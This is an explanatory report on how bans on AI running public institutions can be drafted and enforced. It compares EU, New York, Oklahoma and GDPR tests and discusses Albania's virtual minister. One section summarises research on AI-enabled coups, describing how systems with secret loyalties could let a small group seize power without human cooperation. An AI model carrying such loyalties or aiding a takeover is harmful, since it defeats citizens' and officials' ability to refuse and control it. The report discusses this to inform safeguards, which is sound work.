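# How rules prohibiting AI from running public institutions can be defined and enforced

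## What it means for AI to run a public institution

Public institutions are the bodies through which a state acts, such as ministries and agencies, courts, town halls, armed forces, state-owned companies, schools and universities. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to search, summarise and draft. A few governments have given an AI system a title or a vote. Albania appointed a virtual minister, and Kazakhstan appointed an AI director at a state fund. Some lawmakers want to forbid such appointments. A rule prohibiting AI from running public institutions reserves certain posts, decisions, duties or uses of force for humans. Such a rule is hard to write because software can do most of the work of running an office even if nobody has put it in charge.

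### Five degrees of involvement

Take a benefits office. A warehouse worker has hurt his back and applies for a disability allowance. Someone or something has to read his medical records, apply the eligibility rules, reach a decision and tell him what it is. AI can take part in that to five degrees:

1. AI drafts. A case officer reads the file and decides the claim. Software summarises the medical records and writes the letter.
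2. AI recommends. Software reads the file and proposes a refusal, with reasons. Nothing happens until the officer signs.
3. AI decides unless a person objects. Software marks the claim for refusal, and the letter goes out on Friday unless the officer stops it.
4. AI decides alone. Software refuses the claim and sends the letter. No official looks at the case unless the worker appeals.
5. AI holds the post. The law treats the system itself as the case officer, or as head of the office, and the system has whatever powers the statute gives to that post.

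An AI system that recommends decisions can look almost identical on an officer's screen to one whose decisions take effect unless she objects, but the results differ when she does nothing. If she is ill for a week, recommended refusals wait for her signature, while refusals that take effect by default go out unread. Under the second system, a shortage of staff therefore leads to decisions made by the AI rather than a backlog.

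Holding a public post is a legal status, and it is a poor guide to how much of the work software does. A government could give a title to a chatbot that decides nothing, or keep a human director whose name is on every letter while software decides every claim. A ban on AI office-holders would apply to the chatbot but not to the software deciding the claims.

Real institutions sit at several points on this scale. In Virginia, a 2025 pilot used an AI agent to recommend changes by flagging contradictory or redundant regulations, but state agencies had to approve any change, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* AI also recommends at the top of the United Arab Emirates' executive, as an adviser to the Cabinet, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. Abu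 Dhabi's AutoGov service is much nearer to AI deciding alone. It renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments, according to Rashid's *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026). The resident consents in advance and need not think about the renewal again. Renewing a car registration when nothing has changed involves little judgment, while refusing a disability claim involves a great deal, so a legislator might sensibly let AI do the first and forbid it from doing the second, even in the same office.

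A ban has to specify how much AI involvement it prohibits, and small differences in wording can greatly change what it covers. The US federal government's own reporting rules show this. In 2024, agencies had to flag AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. In 2025, the test became whether the output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Among the uses that could be matched across the two years, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 that lost their flag, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Most flagged uses (85%) kept their status, but the change removed the flag from some systems that make recommendations, and recommendations can settle a case in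 practice. An officer who must clear 120 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has under four minutes for each. She may well end up rubber-stamping, which means approving the system's output without considering the case. The office will then have moved from AI recommending to AI deciding without any change in its rules.

### What each institution would keep for people

The benefits office belongs to the executive. Other institutions hold different powers, and a ban reserves something different in each.

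| Institution | Power a ban would reserve to people |
|---|---|
| Executive (ministries, agencies) | Granting, refusing and penalising under the law; making regulations; spending public money |
| Courts | Finding the facts, interpreting the law and giving judgment |
| Local government | Council votes, permits, local taxes and services such as housing |
| Armed forces | Authorising and controlling the use of weapons |
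| State-owned companies | Directors' votes on investment, contracts and senior appointments |
| Schools and universities | Teaching, grading, admission and discipline |

The claim that some powers belong only to the people appointed to hold them is clearest in the courts. In 2025, after two federal district judges retracted inaccurate orders that their clerks and interns had drafted with generative AI, the US Senate Judiciary Committee declared that "The Senate confirms federal judges – not computer software" (quoted in the Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI*). A rule that only humans may be judges would not have prevented these errors, because the AI was used only for drafting, and the drafts were issued as orders without enough checking.

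For the armed forces, the argument rests more on the stakes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, under which Congress may delegate power to an agency only for limited purposes and with a guiding principle. Caputo suggests by analogy that humans might have to settle the rules for autonomous AI in the military themselves, or at least oversee them closely, because lives depend on those rules.

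### How far governments have gone

The best public count of government AI use is the US federal inventory for 2025, which lists 3,611 uses and was last updated by the White House budget office in April 2026. It leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026), and agencies compile their own entries. GovExec puts the growth over 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%, because they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply roughly 2,130.

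The number of AI uses is weak evidence of whether people or AI make the decisions. Of the 3,611 uses, 445, or about one in eight, are labeled "high-impact", and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Benefits work is still well represented. The Social Security Administration lists 17 uses that support services and benefits processing, just over half of its total. According to Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 systems, some of which help process benefits. The department has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses.

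Contractors also exercise some public power. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of American public health insurance for older people. Insurers there use algorithms to review, approve and deny care in plans that cover about thirty million people.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target. It plans to move half of its government sectors, services and processes to "agentic" AI by April 2028. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan) describes an agent as software that, unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, carries out tasks on its own, manages processes and coordinates several actions. In a benefits office in late 2026, an agent can open a claim, request missing records, work out the entitlement, write the letter and start the payment. For routine claims, whether AI decides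 alone now depends more on what the law and the office's managers permit than on what the software can do.

### Reasons for a ban

Supporters of a ban have several arguments, and they support bans at different points on the scale.

The most familiar objection concerns accountability. If an official refuses a worker's claim, the worker can complain to the official's superior, sue the agency or vote against the government, and each of these steps requires a person who can answer for the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) treats the ability to identify the responsible official or institution as a precondition of any review, because nobody can contest or punish an act that they cannot attribute to anyone. This is a strong argument against letting an AI system hold the official's post, since nobody can dismiss, fine or vote out software in a way that would matter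 to it. It is a weaker argument against letting AI decide alone while a person holds the post, because a statute could make the head of the office answer for every decision the software makes, much as she now answers for junior staff whose files she never opens.

Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines it sociologically, as people's belief that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. A perfectly accurate benefits system could lack legitimacy in this sense if claimants cannot tell why it refused them, who wrote its rules or how to have the decision reviewed. But Abiri's remedies are public rulebooks, plain-language reasons and impartial review, and an office could offer all of these without a ban on AI. If legitimacy depends on what a public accepts, the case for a ban will also vary from country to country. Rashid cites a 2026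 survey in which 86% of people in the Emirates trusted their government to do the right thing, against 53% across 28 other countries. The survey measured trust in the government rather than in its software, but it helps to explain why Abu Dhabi can offer a service that many electorates might refuse.

Even when an AI system makes as many errors as human officers, its errors can be concentrated among claimants with similar circumstances. If either gets 2% of 500,000 claims wrong in a year, that is 10,000 wrong decisions. Human errors are more scattered, because one officer's repeated mistake affects only that officer's files. A system that misreads irregular earnings does so for every claimant who has them, possibly within a week, and no colleague is handling similar claims differently. However, Caputo (2025) argues that once someone has found the fault in an algorithm, correcting it is often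 easier than correcting a person. Together these points favour a human check before refusals take effect, at least until an office knows how its system fails.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of explicit controls such as elections and, perhaps more importantly, because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices, apply laws and fight. This need gives people influence over what the state does, since officials use discretion and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. AI could reduce the state's need for people in all these roles, even if no one intends it. Competition with other states and tight budgets push each government to automate, and so does the appeal of a workforce that never challenges its orders.

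In the milder version of this future, elections continue and politicians still sign the decisions, but they rely on AI to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is. AI drafts and recommends everywhere at once. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a rule that protects only titles and final signatures would leave most of the problem in place, and addressing it would require a rule that keeps people doing the work.

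Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would run so smoothly. In his view, such scenarios treat technology as the driver of everything and count only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out conflict, organised resistance and people changing their minds. Inventors may make a technology possible, but people choose whether to use it. Bans on AI in government seem to be the sort of resistance he has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that economic pressure will reach the politicians who would have to uphold such bans, because firms that gain from automation can spend their gains on influencing policy. The disagreement depends on how long a ban would last once it became expensive, and neither side can show much evidence on that yet.

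The last argument concerns coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to take control and officials to keep the state working afterwards, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group could manage without these people, particularly if the systems obey one leader, have secret loyalties built in, or are far more capable than anything others can use. A ban adopted beforehand would ensure that the army and the ministries still consist largely of people who can refuse when a coup is attempted, although it would not deter those already prepared to break the constitution. A ban therefore matters most in the armed forces and the police.

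### Reasons against

The plainest objection to requiring human decisions is that people cost money and take time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that at a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and contract cuts. He wanted agents to "do the work, and then report back to us", though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop, and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, in that whoever hands it over remains responsible. Rojas was speaking about IT work, but the budget problem also applies to benefit claims. If a legislature requires a human decision but doesn't fund the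 staff to make it, claimants will wait longer or officers will rubber-stamp decisions.

Government by people is already slow. Caputo gives the example of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and meant processing 700,000 public comments. AI could shorten such work, and could also help courts, legislators and the public search the huge records that agencies produce. A ban broad enough to cover drafting and analysis would lose both benefits and leave officials harder to oversee than they need to be.

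The other objection is that human decisions are often bad. Research that Caputo cites suggests that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail cases. The best-known warning in this field is a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that risk-scoring software rated Black suspects as more dangerous than white suspects with longer and more serious records. Some systems are better than the people they would replace and some are worse, and only testing can show which. But a judge can use a good risk score and still make the decision, so most of the gain in accuracy is available when AI only recommends, although some is lost whenever a judge overrides a score that was right. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on AI recommendations but weaker against a ban on AI deciding alone.

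Schneier and Sanders would instead ask whether a given use of AI concentrates power or spreads it. They don't object to an independent judge choosing and consulting an AI model, but they worry about one company's product becoming the standard tool of the whole judiciary. A ban based on the five degrees treats these two cases alike.

### Four kinds of rule

Legislators who want a prohibition can choose one or more of four kinds. An office rule allows only a human being to hold a given post or cast a given vote. A decision rule requires a human being to make, or finally approve, a given kind of decision. This forbids AI from deciding alone and, if the rule is carefully worded, it also stops AI decisions from taking effect just because nobody objects. A duties rule forbids passing public employees' work to an AI system, and can cover even the drafting of documents. A force rule requires a human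 being to authorise or control the use of weapons.

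## Defining the systems and the acts a ban covers

Each of these rules needs to define which software it covers and which uses of that software it prohibits. An office rule needs very little of either definition because it can reserve the post for a human. Decision rules and duties rules need much more. A decision rule that covers only "AI" may miss a crude formula that cuts off thousands of claimants. One that forbids decisions made "solely" by software may stop applying once an agency has an employee click a button to approve each one.

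### Which software counts

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this capacity to infer as essential. Software has it if its developers used machine learning to derive a model from data, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. Software that only carries out rules that people wrote lacks it, as do simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the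 Act authoritatively.

New York's legislature instead based its definition on what officials use the software for. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2024) covers software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". It expressly includes systems that apply predefined rules, but exempts basic tools such as calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets and email, and software for internal housekeeping such as ordering office supplies. The state amended the Act in February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, but the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* still includes the phrase "automate, support, or replace".

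The two approaches disagree about much of the software that a benefits office might use.

| Software | EU AI Act | New York, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past claims to predict who is ineligible | Covered | Covered |
| Expert system that reasons from encoded medical knowledge | Covered | Covered |
| Logistic regression score | Disputed | Covered |
| Fixed rule that officials wrote, such as "stop payment if no medical certificate arrives within 30 days" | Not covered | Covered |
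| Ordinary spreadsheet that calculates entitlements | Not covered | Depends on how one reads the exemption |
| Spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant | Probably covered | Depends on how one reads the exemption |

Logistic regression, a standard way to score people, adds up weighted facts about a person, such as missed payments and years in work, and converts the total into a probability. Developers usually fit the weights to past data, which sounds like machine learning, but the result is a formula short enough to write on a page. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over this method delayed the guidelines. The published guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", but it is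 unclear whether this excludes a regression that scores people. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) treats regression as outside the definition, while *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports that regulators and practitioners are still unsure.

The definition helps determine who can be fined for breaching the Act's prohibitions, and those fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary, the definition "leaves many unanswered questions". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, on the other side of the debate, reached a similar view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

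For a ban on AI in government, the bigger gap is probably the exclusion of systems that follow rules written by people. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* relays a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana that such an exclusion could leave out eligibility and scoring algorithms that carry substantial risks. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, sent welfare recipients around 433,000 faulty debt notices before the government scrapped it in 2020. Its central method was to average a person's income over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he was claiming. This calculation needs no machine learning, so a ban that used the EU definition of AI might well not have covered it.

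Fixed rules are also hard to distinguish from expert systems. The European Commission counts software as AI if it reasons from rules that experts have encoded, but not if it merely executes rules. Software that applies the same eligibility rules could therefore be included or excluded, depending on how the vendor programmed it.

New York's definition avoids this problem but covers much routine software. *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams 2024) reports objections that two former deputy commissioners of the state tax department raised before the governor had signed the bill. Argi O'Leary said the department's automated business rules process returns, issue refunds, choose taxpayers to audit and collect overdue debts. The definition would cover all of these, although she knew of no AI at the agency. The bill also required an impact assessment 30 days before a new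 system or a material change went live. O'Leary feared that each time the department spotted a new kind of fraud, it would have to stop processing returns for a month or knowingly pay the fraudsters. The department said its fraud-detection systems and a specialist team stopped more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013.

But O'Leary's complaint is mostly about the 30-day wait, and her former colleague Bill Comiskey's is mostly about the burden of the assessments. Both complaints arise because the bill imposes the same duties on every system it covers. Patrick Lyons, legislative director of a union backing the bill, described it as primarily a transparency measure, and a broad definition makes sense for transparency. In an outright ban, the same definition would forbid nearly everything, because the word "support" would cover software that summarises a medical file. A legislature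 can keep the broad definition of the software if it forbids a much narrower set of acts.

New York's exemption for spreadsheets is ambiguous. The list of exempt tools ends with the words "and that do not materially affect the rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare" of individuals. If that condition applies to the whole list, a spreadsheet that calculates disability allowances is covered by the Act. If it applies only to the last item, internal management tools, an agency could run its entire eligibility process in a spreadsheet and stay exempt. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the grammar allows both. Many spreadsheets also now come with AI assistants. The Commission anticipated this and excluded only spreadsheets without AI features, whereas New York exempted spreadsheets by name.

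### How much the software may decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't depend on a definition of AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, even a simple if-then program can be covered if it evaluates something about the person. A door that only matches fingerprints isn't covered because it makes no such evaluation.

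The word "solely" can be read in different ways. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". On a literal reading, a single click by an employee is an intervention. On Helbing's stricter reading, only a relevant human step in the decision would take it outside the article. The United Kingdom has put a similar idea into statute, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

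The CJEU also widened the EU test in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

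The court disagreed. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that software produced the score, and the court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Where a score plays such a "determining role", the score is itself the decision, even if somebody at the bank formally makes another one later.

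The judges worried about evasion. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. A government that buys a fraud model from a contractor can easily create the same gap.

The SCHUFA test is useful because it can be checked with figures. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claimants in a month and clerks stop the benefits of 980. Under a literal reading of "solely", all 980 would count as human decisions. A court following SCHUFA would notice the 98% and ask whether the flag had determined the outcome. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judgment depends on a finding of fact about how strongly lenders relied on the score, so each new system needs its own evidence. The court gave no percentage that would meet the test, and a high rate of agreement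 could also mean that the model is good and the clerks checked it carefully.

Article 22 restricts governments less than it restricts banks, because it allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The CJEU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, but a parliament that wants software to decide benefit claims can legislate for it. The prohibition may also change. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*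 that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own.

Oklahoma's HB 3545 used a different threshold, whether AI is the "primary basis" for a decision. It passed the state House in 2026, unanimously according to Ungovr's summary of Oklahoma's AI law, but stalled in the Senate. According to Autumn Mathews of the House research staff, the bill would ban a few uses outright, such as deceptive deepfakes and real-time biometric surveillance without a warrant, and require human oversight of high-risk decisions.

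A "primary basis" test is stronger than a "solely" test because it can apply even when a person takes part in the decision. But an official who has read both a file and a recommendation can rarely prove which one determined the decision. Federal agencies have already used the similar phrase "principal basis" to take tools off the high-impact list.

A more serious problem is that HB 3545 requires human oversight only for high-risk decisions, but counts a decision as high-risk only if it lacks meaningful human review. An agency that believes its clerks review cases properly will conclude that it makes no high-risk decisions and so has no oversight duty. To prove the agency wrong, an auditor would first have to show that the review was not meaningful, even though the oversight duty was supposed to ensure that it was. The rule therefore depends on how "meaningful human review" is interpreted,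 and the agency will usually be the first to interpret it.

New York's 2024 Act is better structured because its scope depends on the subject of the decision. It covers decisions that concern public benefits, have a material impact on someone's rights, safety or welfare, or affect a legal right. An agency may not use the system for these decisions without "continued and operational meaningful human review". A lack of review therefore breaches the Act, whereas in Oklahoma it would have been the condition for the rule to apply.

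California may soon have a fourth test, based on whether AI replaced human decision-making in making a law. Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 that would prohibit this. Any law made that way would be invalid, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI...* (2026). The amendment would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber and then voter approval.

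Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislation against the use of AI needs "a level of precision" about what is off limits and to whom. He also questioned how anyone could tell AI-assisted drafting from cases where a machine had in effect made the choice. Krell did not explain who would determine AI's role in a law, or how. On scope, she replied that research and analysis would still be allowed, including compiling, comparing and summarising laws, and she does not want an outright ban on AI drafting.

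That answers the fear that legislators would have to give up a useful tool, but it does not answer most of Calo's objection. Legislators already introduce bills that staff or lobbyists wrote, sometimes with few changes. If a member's vote is enough to make a law a human decision, the amendment would almost never apply, because a member always votes. If the vote is not enough, a court would have to determine how much thought legislators gave the text. Even proof that a chatbot wrote every word, which is hard to get, would not show that. Krell's text would also have to specify whose use of AI counts, since a lobbyist could have AI choose the policy and write the bill, then hand it to a member who has never used a chatbot.

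### A benefit stopped in ten seconds

Suppose the warehouse worker with the bad back won his disability allowance and has received it for a year. Overnight, a machine-learning model that a contractor trained on past claims flags him as probably no longer eligible. In the morning a clerk opens the flag, sees a name, a score and two buttons, and presses "approve" after ten seconds. The allowance stops on Friday. The clerk had taken the training course and had the power to press "reject". Clerks in the office approve 97 of every 100 flags.

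The model counts as AI under the EU definition and as an automated decision-making system under New York's. If a fixed rule replaced the model, the EU definition would not cover the case, whatever the clerk did. The tests for the act give less clear-cut results. The Krell row applies her wording beyond its original scope, since the amendment concerns only lawmaking.

| Test | Does it catch the case? | Why |
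|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated, read literally (GDPR Article 22) | No | A clerk approved the flag before the allowance stopped |
| No "meaningful human involvement" (UK Article 22A) | Probably | Ten seconds with a score and no file is hard to call meaningful |
| "Determining role" (SCHUFA) | Probably | The benefit almost always stops after a flag, so the flag can itself be the decision |
| "Primary basis" (Oklahoma HB 3545) | Only if the review was not meaningful | The clerk saw little except the score, but a finding of meaningful review would take the decision out of the high-risk category |
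| "Replacing human decision-making" (Krell) | Unclear | The clerk formally decided, while the model did all the evaluating |
| Covered system without meaningful human review (New York, 2024) | Covered, but the breach is arguable | The clerk had the training and authority that the Act requires |

Without the clerk, every one of these tests would catch the case. They disagree only about how much her ten seconds are worth.

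SCHUFA probably applies here, but this is not certain because the court was dealing with two organisations, one that scored and one that lent, whereas here the agency's own clerk acts on the flag. The court's reasoning about evasion carries over well, particularly if the contractor won't reveal how its model works, but a government lawyer would certainly raise the difference. Even if the claimant won that argument, the state could point to a national law authorising automated decisions, and the dispute would then be about whether that law's safeguards were good enough.

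New York's result comes from a gap in the 2024 Act's wording. Meaningful human review, in the full sense, requires a person who understands the system, has the authority to change the result and actually considers the case. The Act requires reviewers who understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, have training in using it, and have "the authority to intervene or alter the decision under review". The clerk meets all of these requirements, but they describe only the reviewer, and nothing in the definition expressly requires her to open the file. A court might read that duty into the words "review, oversight and control", but an agency could argue that a trained clerk with a working "reject" button is enough. Evidence from other settings suggests that reviewers like her often rubber-stamp the system's results.

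Coverage also depends on the type of benefit, because New York's definition of a public assistance benefit excludes federal programmes, even those the state administers. If the worker's allowance were federal, his lawyer would have to rely on the Act's separate category for decisions with a material impact on a person's welfare. That category seems to fit, although the state could argue that the legislature meant to exclude federal benefits.

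### What a sound definition needs

The definition should cover software broadly, regardless of technique, as New York's does. Officials should not be able to escape a ban by replacing a neural network with a regression, or a regression with a list of rules. The EU definition was written for a different purpose. It determines which systems fall under a law that, according to the Commission, imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems.

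The list of forbidden acts must then narrow the ban. It should name important decisions by subject, such as stopping a benefit, revoking a licence or removing a child from a home, and it should apply whether or not the agency thinks its review is meaningful. The law can treat the software as the decision-maker when its output takes effect unless someone objects, or when outcomes follow its output in nearly all cases. For the second test, a legislature could set a number, which the CJEU did not do. If officials accept more than, say, 95% of recommendations to refuse or stop a benefit, the law would presume that the software decided, and the agency could rebut this by showing that its reviewers catch errors. Any such number will be somewhat arbitrary, and agencies may start rejecting a few recommendations for show, so the presumption can't be the only safeguard.

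For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer must also consider the case, with the evidence in front of her and enough time to read it. A fixed minimum review time would be easy to game and wrong for simple cases, but the law can require the reviewer to have the file open and to give a reason in her own words.

A ban should expressly mention contractors. New York's Act applies to "any entity acting on behalf of such agency" and to use of a system "directly or indirectly", and it forbids agencies from buying covered systems that lack meaningful human review. Those provisions would cover the firm that built the flagging model, but they would not by themselves solve OQ's problem, in which the body that deals with the citizen can't explain a score because the supplier keeps the method secret. A ban should therefore require contracts to make suppliers disclose their methods to the agency. It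 should also name the branches of government it covers. New York's Act leaves out the legislature and judiciary, and Krell's amendment covers only the legislature, so a state that copied both would have no rule for its courts.

Exemptions work better when they depend on effects than when they list products, because the same spreadsheet software can be used for harmless tasks or to determine who gets food aid. Michelle Merola, a lawyer whom Williams quotes, suggested exempting some tax operations if taxpayers can appeal the preliminary determinations that software generates. This is reasonable for a letter asking for more information, since the taxpayer loses nothing while a person reviews the reply. It would be a poor exemption for stopped benefits, because the claimant goes without income until the appeal succeeds. A legislature could also exempt decisions that give people everything they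 asked for, which would let agencies keep using software to issue routine refunds and renew licences. Some undeserving applicants would get money, but an agency can measure that.

Finally, definitions can become outdated. The Commission suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only "basic data processing" and so falls outside the AI Act. In a ban, that test would exempt software simply because it was old, eventually including today's language models. It is safer to let a regulator add systems and decisions to the law's lists quickly but require a legislative vote to remove them. A new setting can also turn a system's recommendations into decisions overnight, even if the legal definition stays the same. New York's 2024 Act required a new impact assessment before any material change that might alter outcomes. That requirement is sensible, but O'Leary's fraud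 example is a reason to let urgent fixes go live immediately, with the assessment due within a few weeks.

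## Barring AI from public office and state company boards

A rule barring AI from an office can be a single sentence, such as "Only a natural person may hold this post." A natural person is a human being. Companies, cities and charities are legal persons, which can own property and sign contracts but are not human. If a government appoints an AI system despite the rule, the appointment is void, meaning that in law it never happened. The system's votes do not count, and nobody has to follow orders issued in its name.

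The two best-known AI appointments, in Albania and Kazakhstan, have both survived even though each country already had rules about who may hold the post.

### Rules that already exist

Many constitutions unintentionally bar AI from some public offices. The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 and to have been a citizen for seven years, and it requires a president to be a natural-born citizen of at least 35. The drafters had young people and foreigners in mind, but the citizenship requirements also exclude software, which cannot become an American citizen. Such unintended rules leave gaps. The US Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for the cabinet secretaries who run the federal departments.

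Company law often already excludes AI from boards. Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person", as the law firm Unicase notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Some jurisdictions, such as the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone inside Kazakhstan with its own commercial rules, let one company serve as a director of another. If software made all of the corporate director's decisions, it would in effect have a seat on the other company's board.

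Several American states have instead denied that AI can be a legal person at all. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since followed, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the debate at the time was mostly about rights for nature and animals. AI is still sometimes an afterthought in such legislation. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 things that can never be persons, including AI, weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

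A ban on AI personhood stops judges from giving AI systems rights and duties of their own, but it does not reserve any public post for humans. Suppose a mayor names a chatbot head of the city's housing office, and the city's rules do not require the head to be a person. An opponent could argue that the post carries duties, such as keeping an oath, and that something incapable of having duties cannot hold it. That is a decent argument, but a court would have to make it because the statute does not. AI Frontiers notes that the laws also do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation.

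The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced, would bar AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any "corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and would void any such appointment. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI from corporate office.

The Ohio wording would clearly cover a state-owned company organised as a corporation. It might cover cities, which Ohio law calls municipal corporations. It probably would not cover a state department, despite the phrase "other legal entity". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and this list consists of businesses. The rest of the bill deals with owners, manufacturers and shell companies, which supports this narrower reading. Adding "or any public office" would remove the doubt.

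| Rule | Would it bar an AI minister or agency head? | Would it bar an AI director of a state company? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and citizenship requirements in a constitution | Only if they cover that post | Rarely |
| Personhood ban alone (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee) | Only by an indirect argument | Only by an indirect argument |
| Company law that requires a natural person (Kazakhstan) | No | Yes |
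| Ban on AI officers and directors (Ohio bill) | Probably not | Yes |
| "Only a natural person may hold any public office or sit on the board of a public body" | Yes | Yes |

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began as a digital assistant on Albania's online portal for government services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to *DW* (2025), a Vox News repost of an article by the German broadcaster DW. President Bajram Begaj formalized the promotion in two decrees, one appointing Rama and the other the cabinet. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described Diella's job as overseeing public procurement, the state's purchases from private firms.

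The decrees made Rama responsible for Diella, so the avatar used the prime minister's speaking time when it first addressed parliament, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. In the speech, it complained that people had hurt it by calling it unconstitutional.

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the Constitution or statute, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). They also said the decrees bypassed the constitutional guarantees for appointing a minister.

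The court rejected the challenge by a majority on October 8, 2026. Its announcement, which appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), begins with the principle that the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. Supporters of a ban could adopt this principle. The judges derived it from the rule of law, so it does not depend on any statute about AI.

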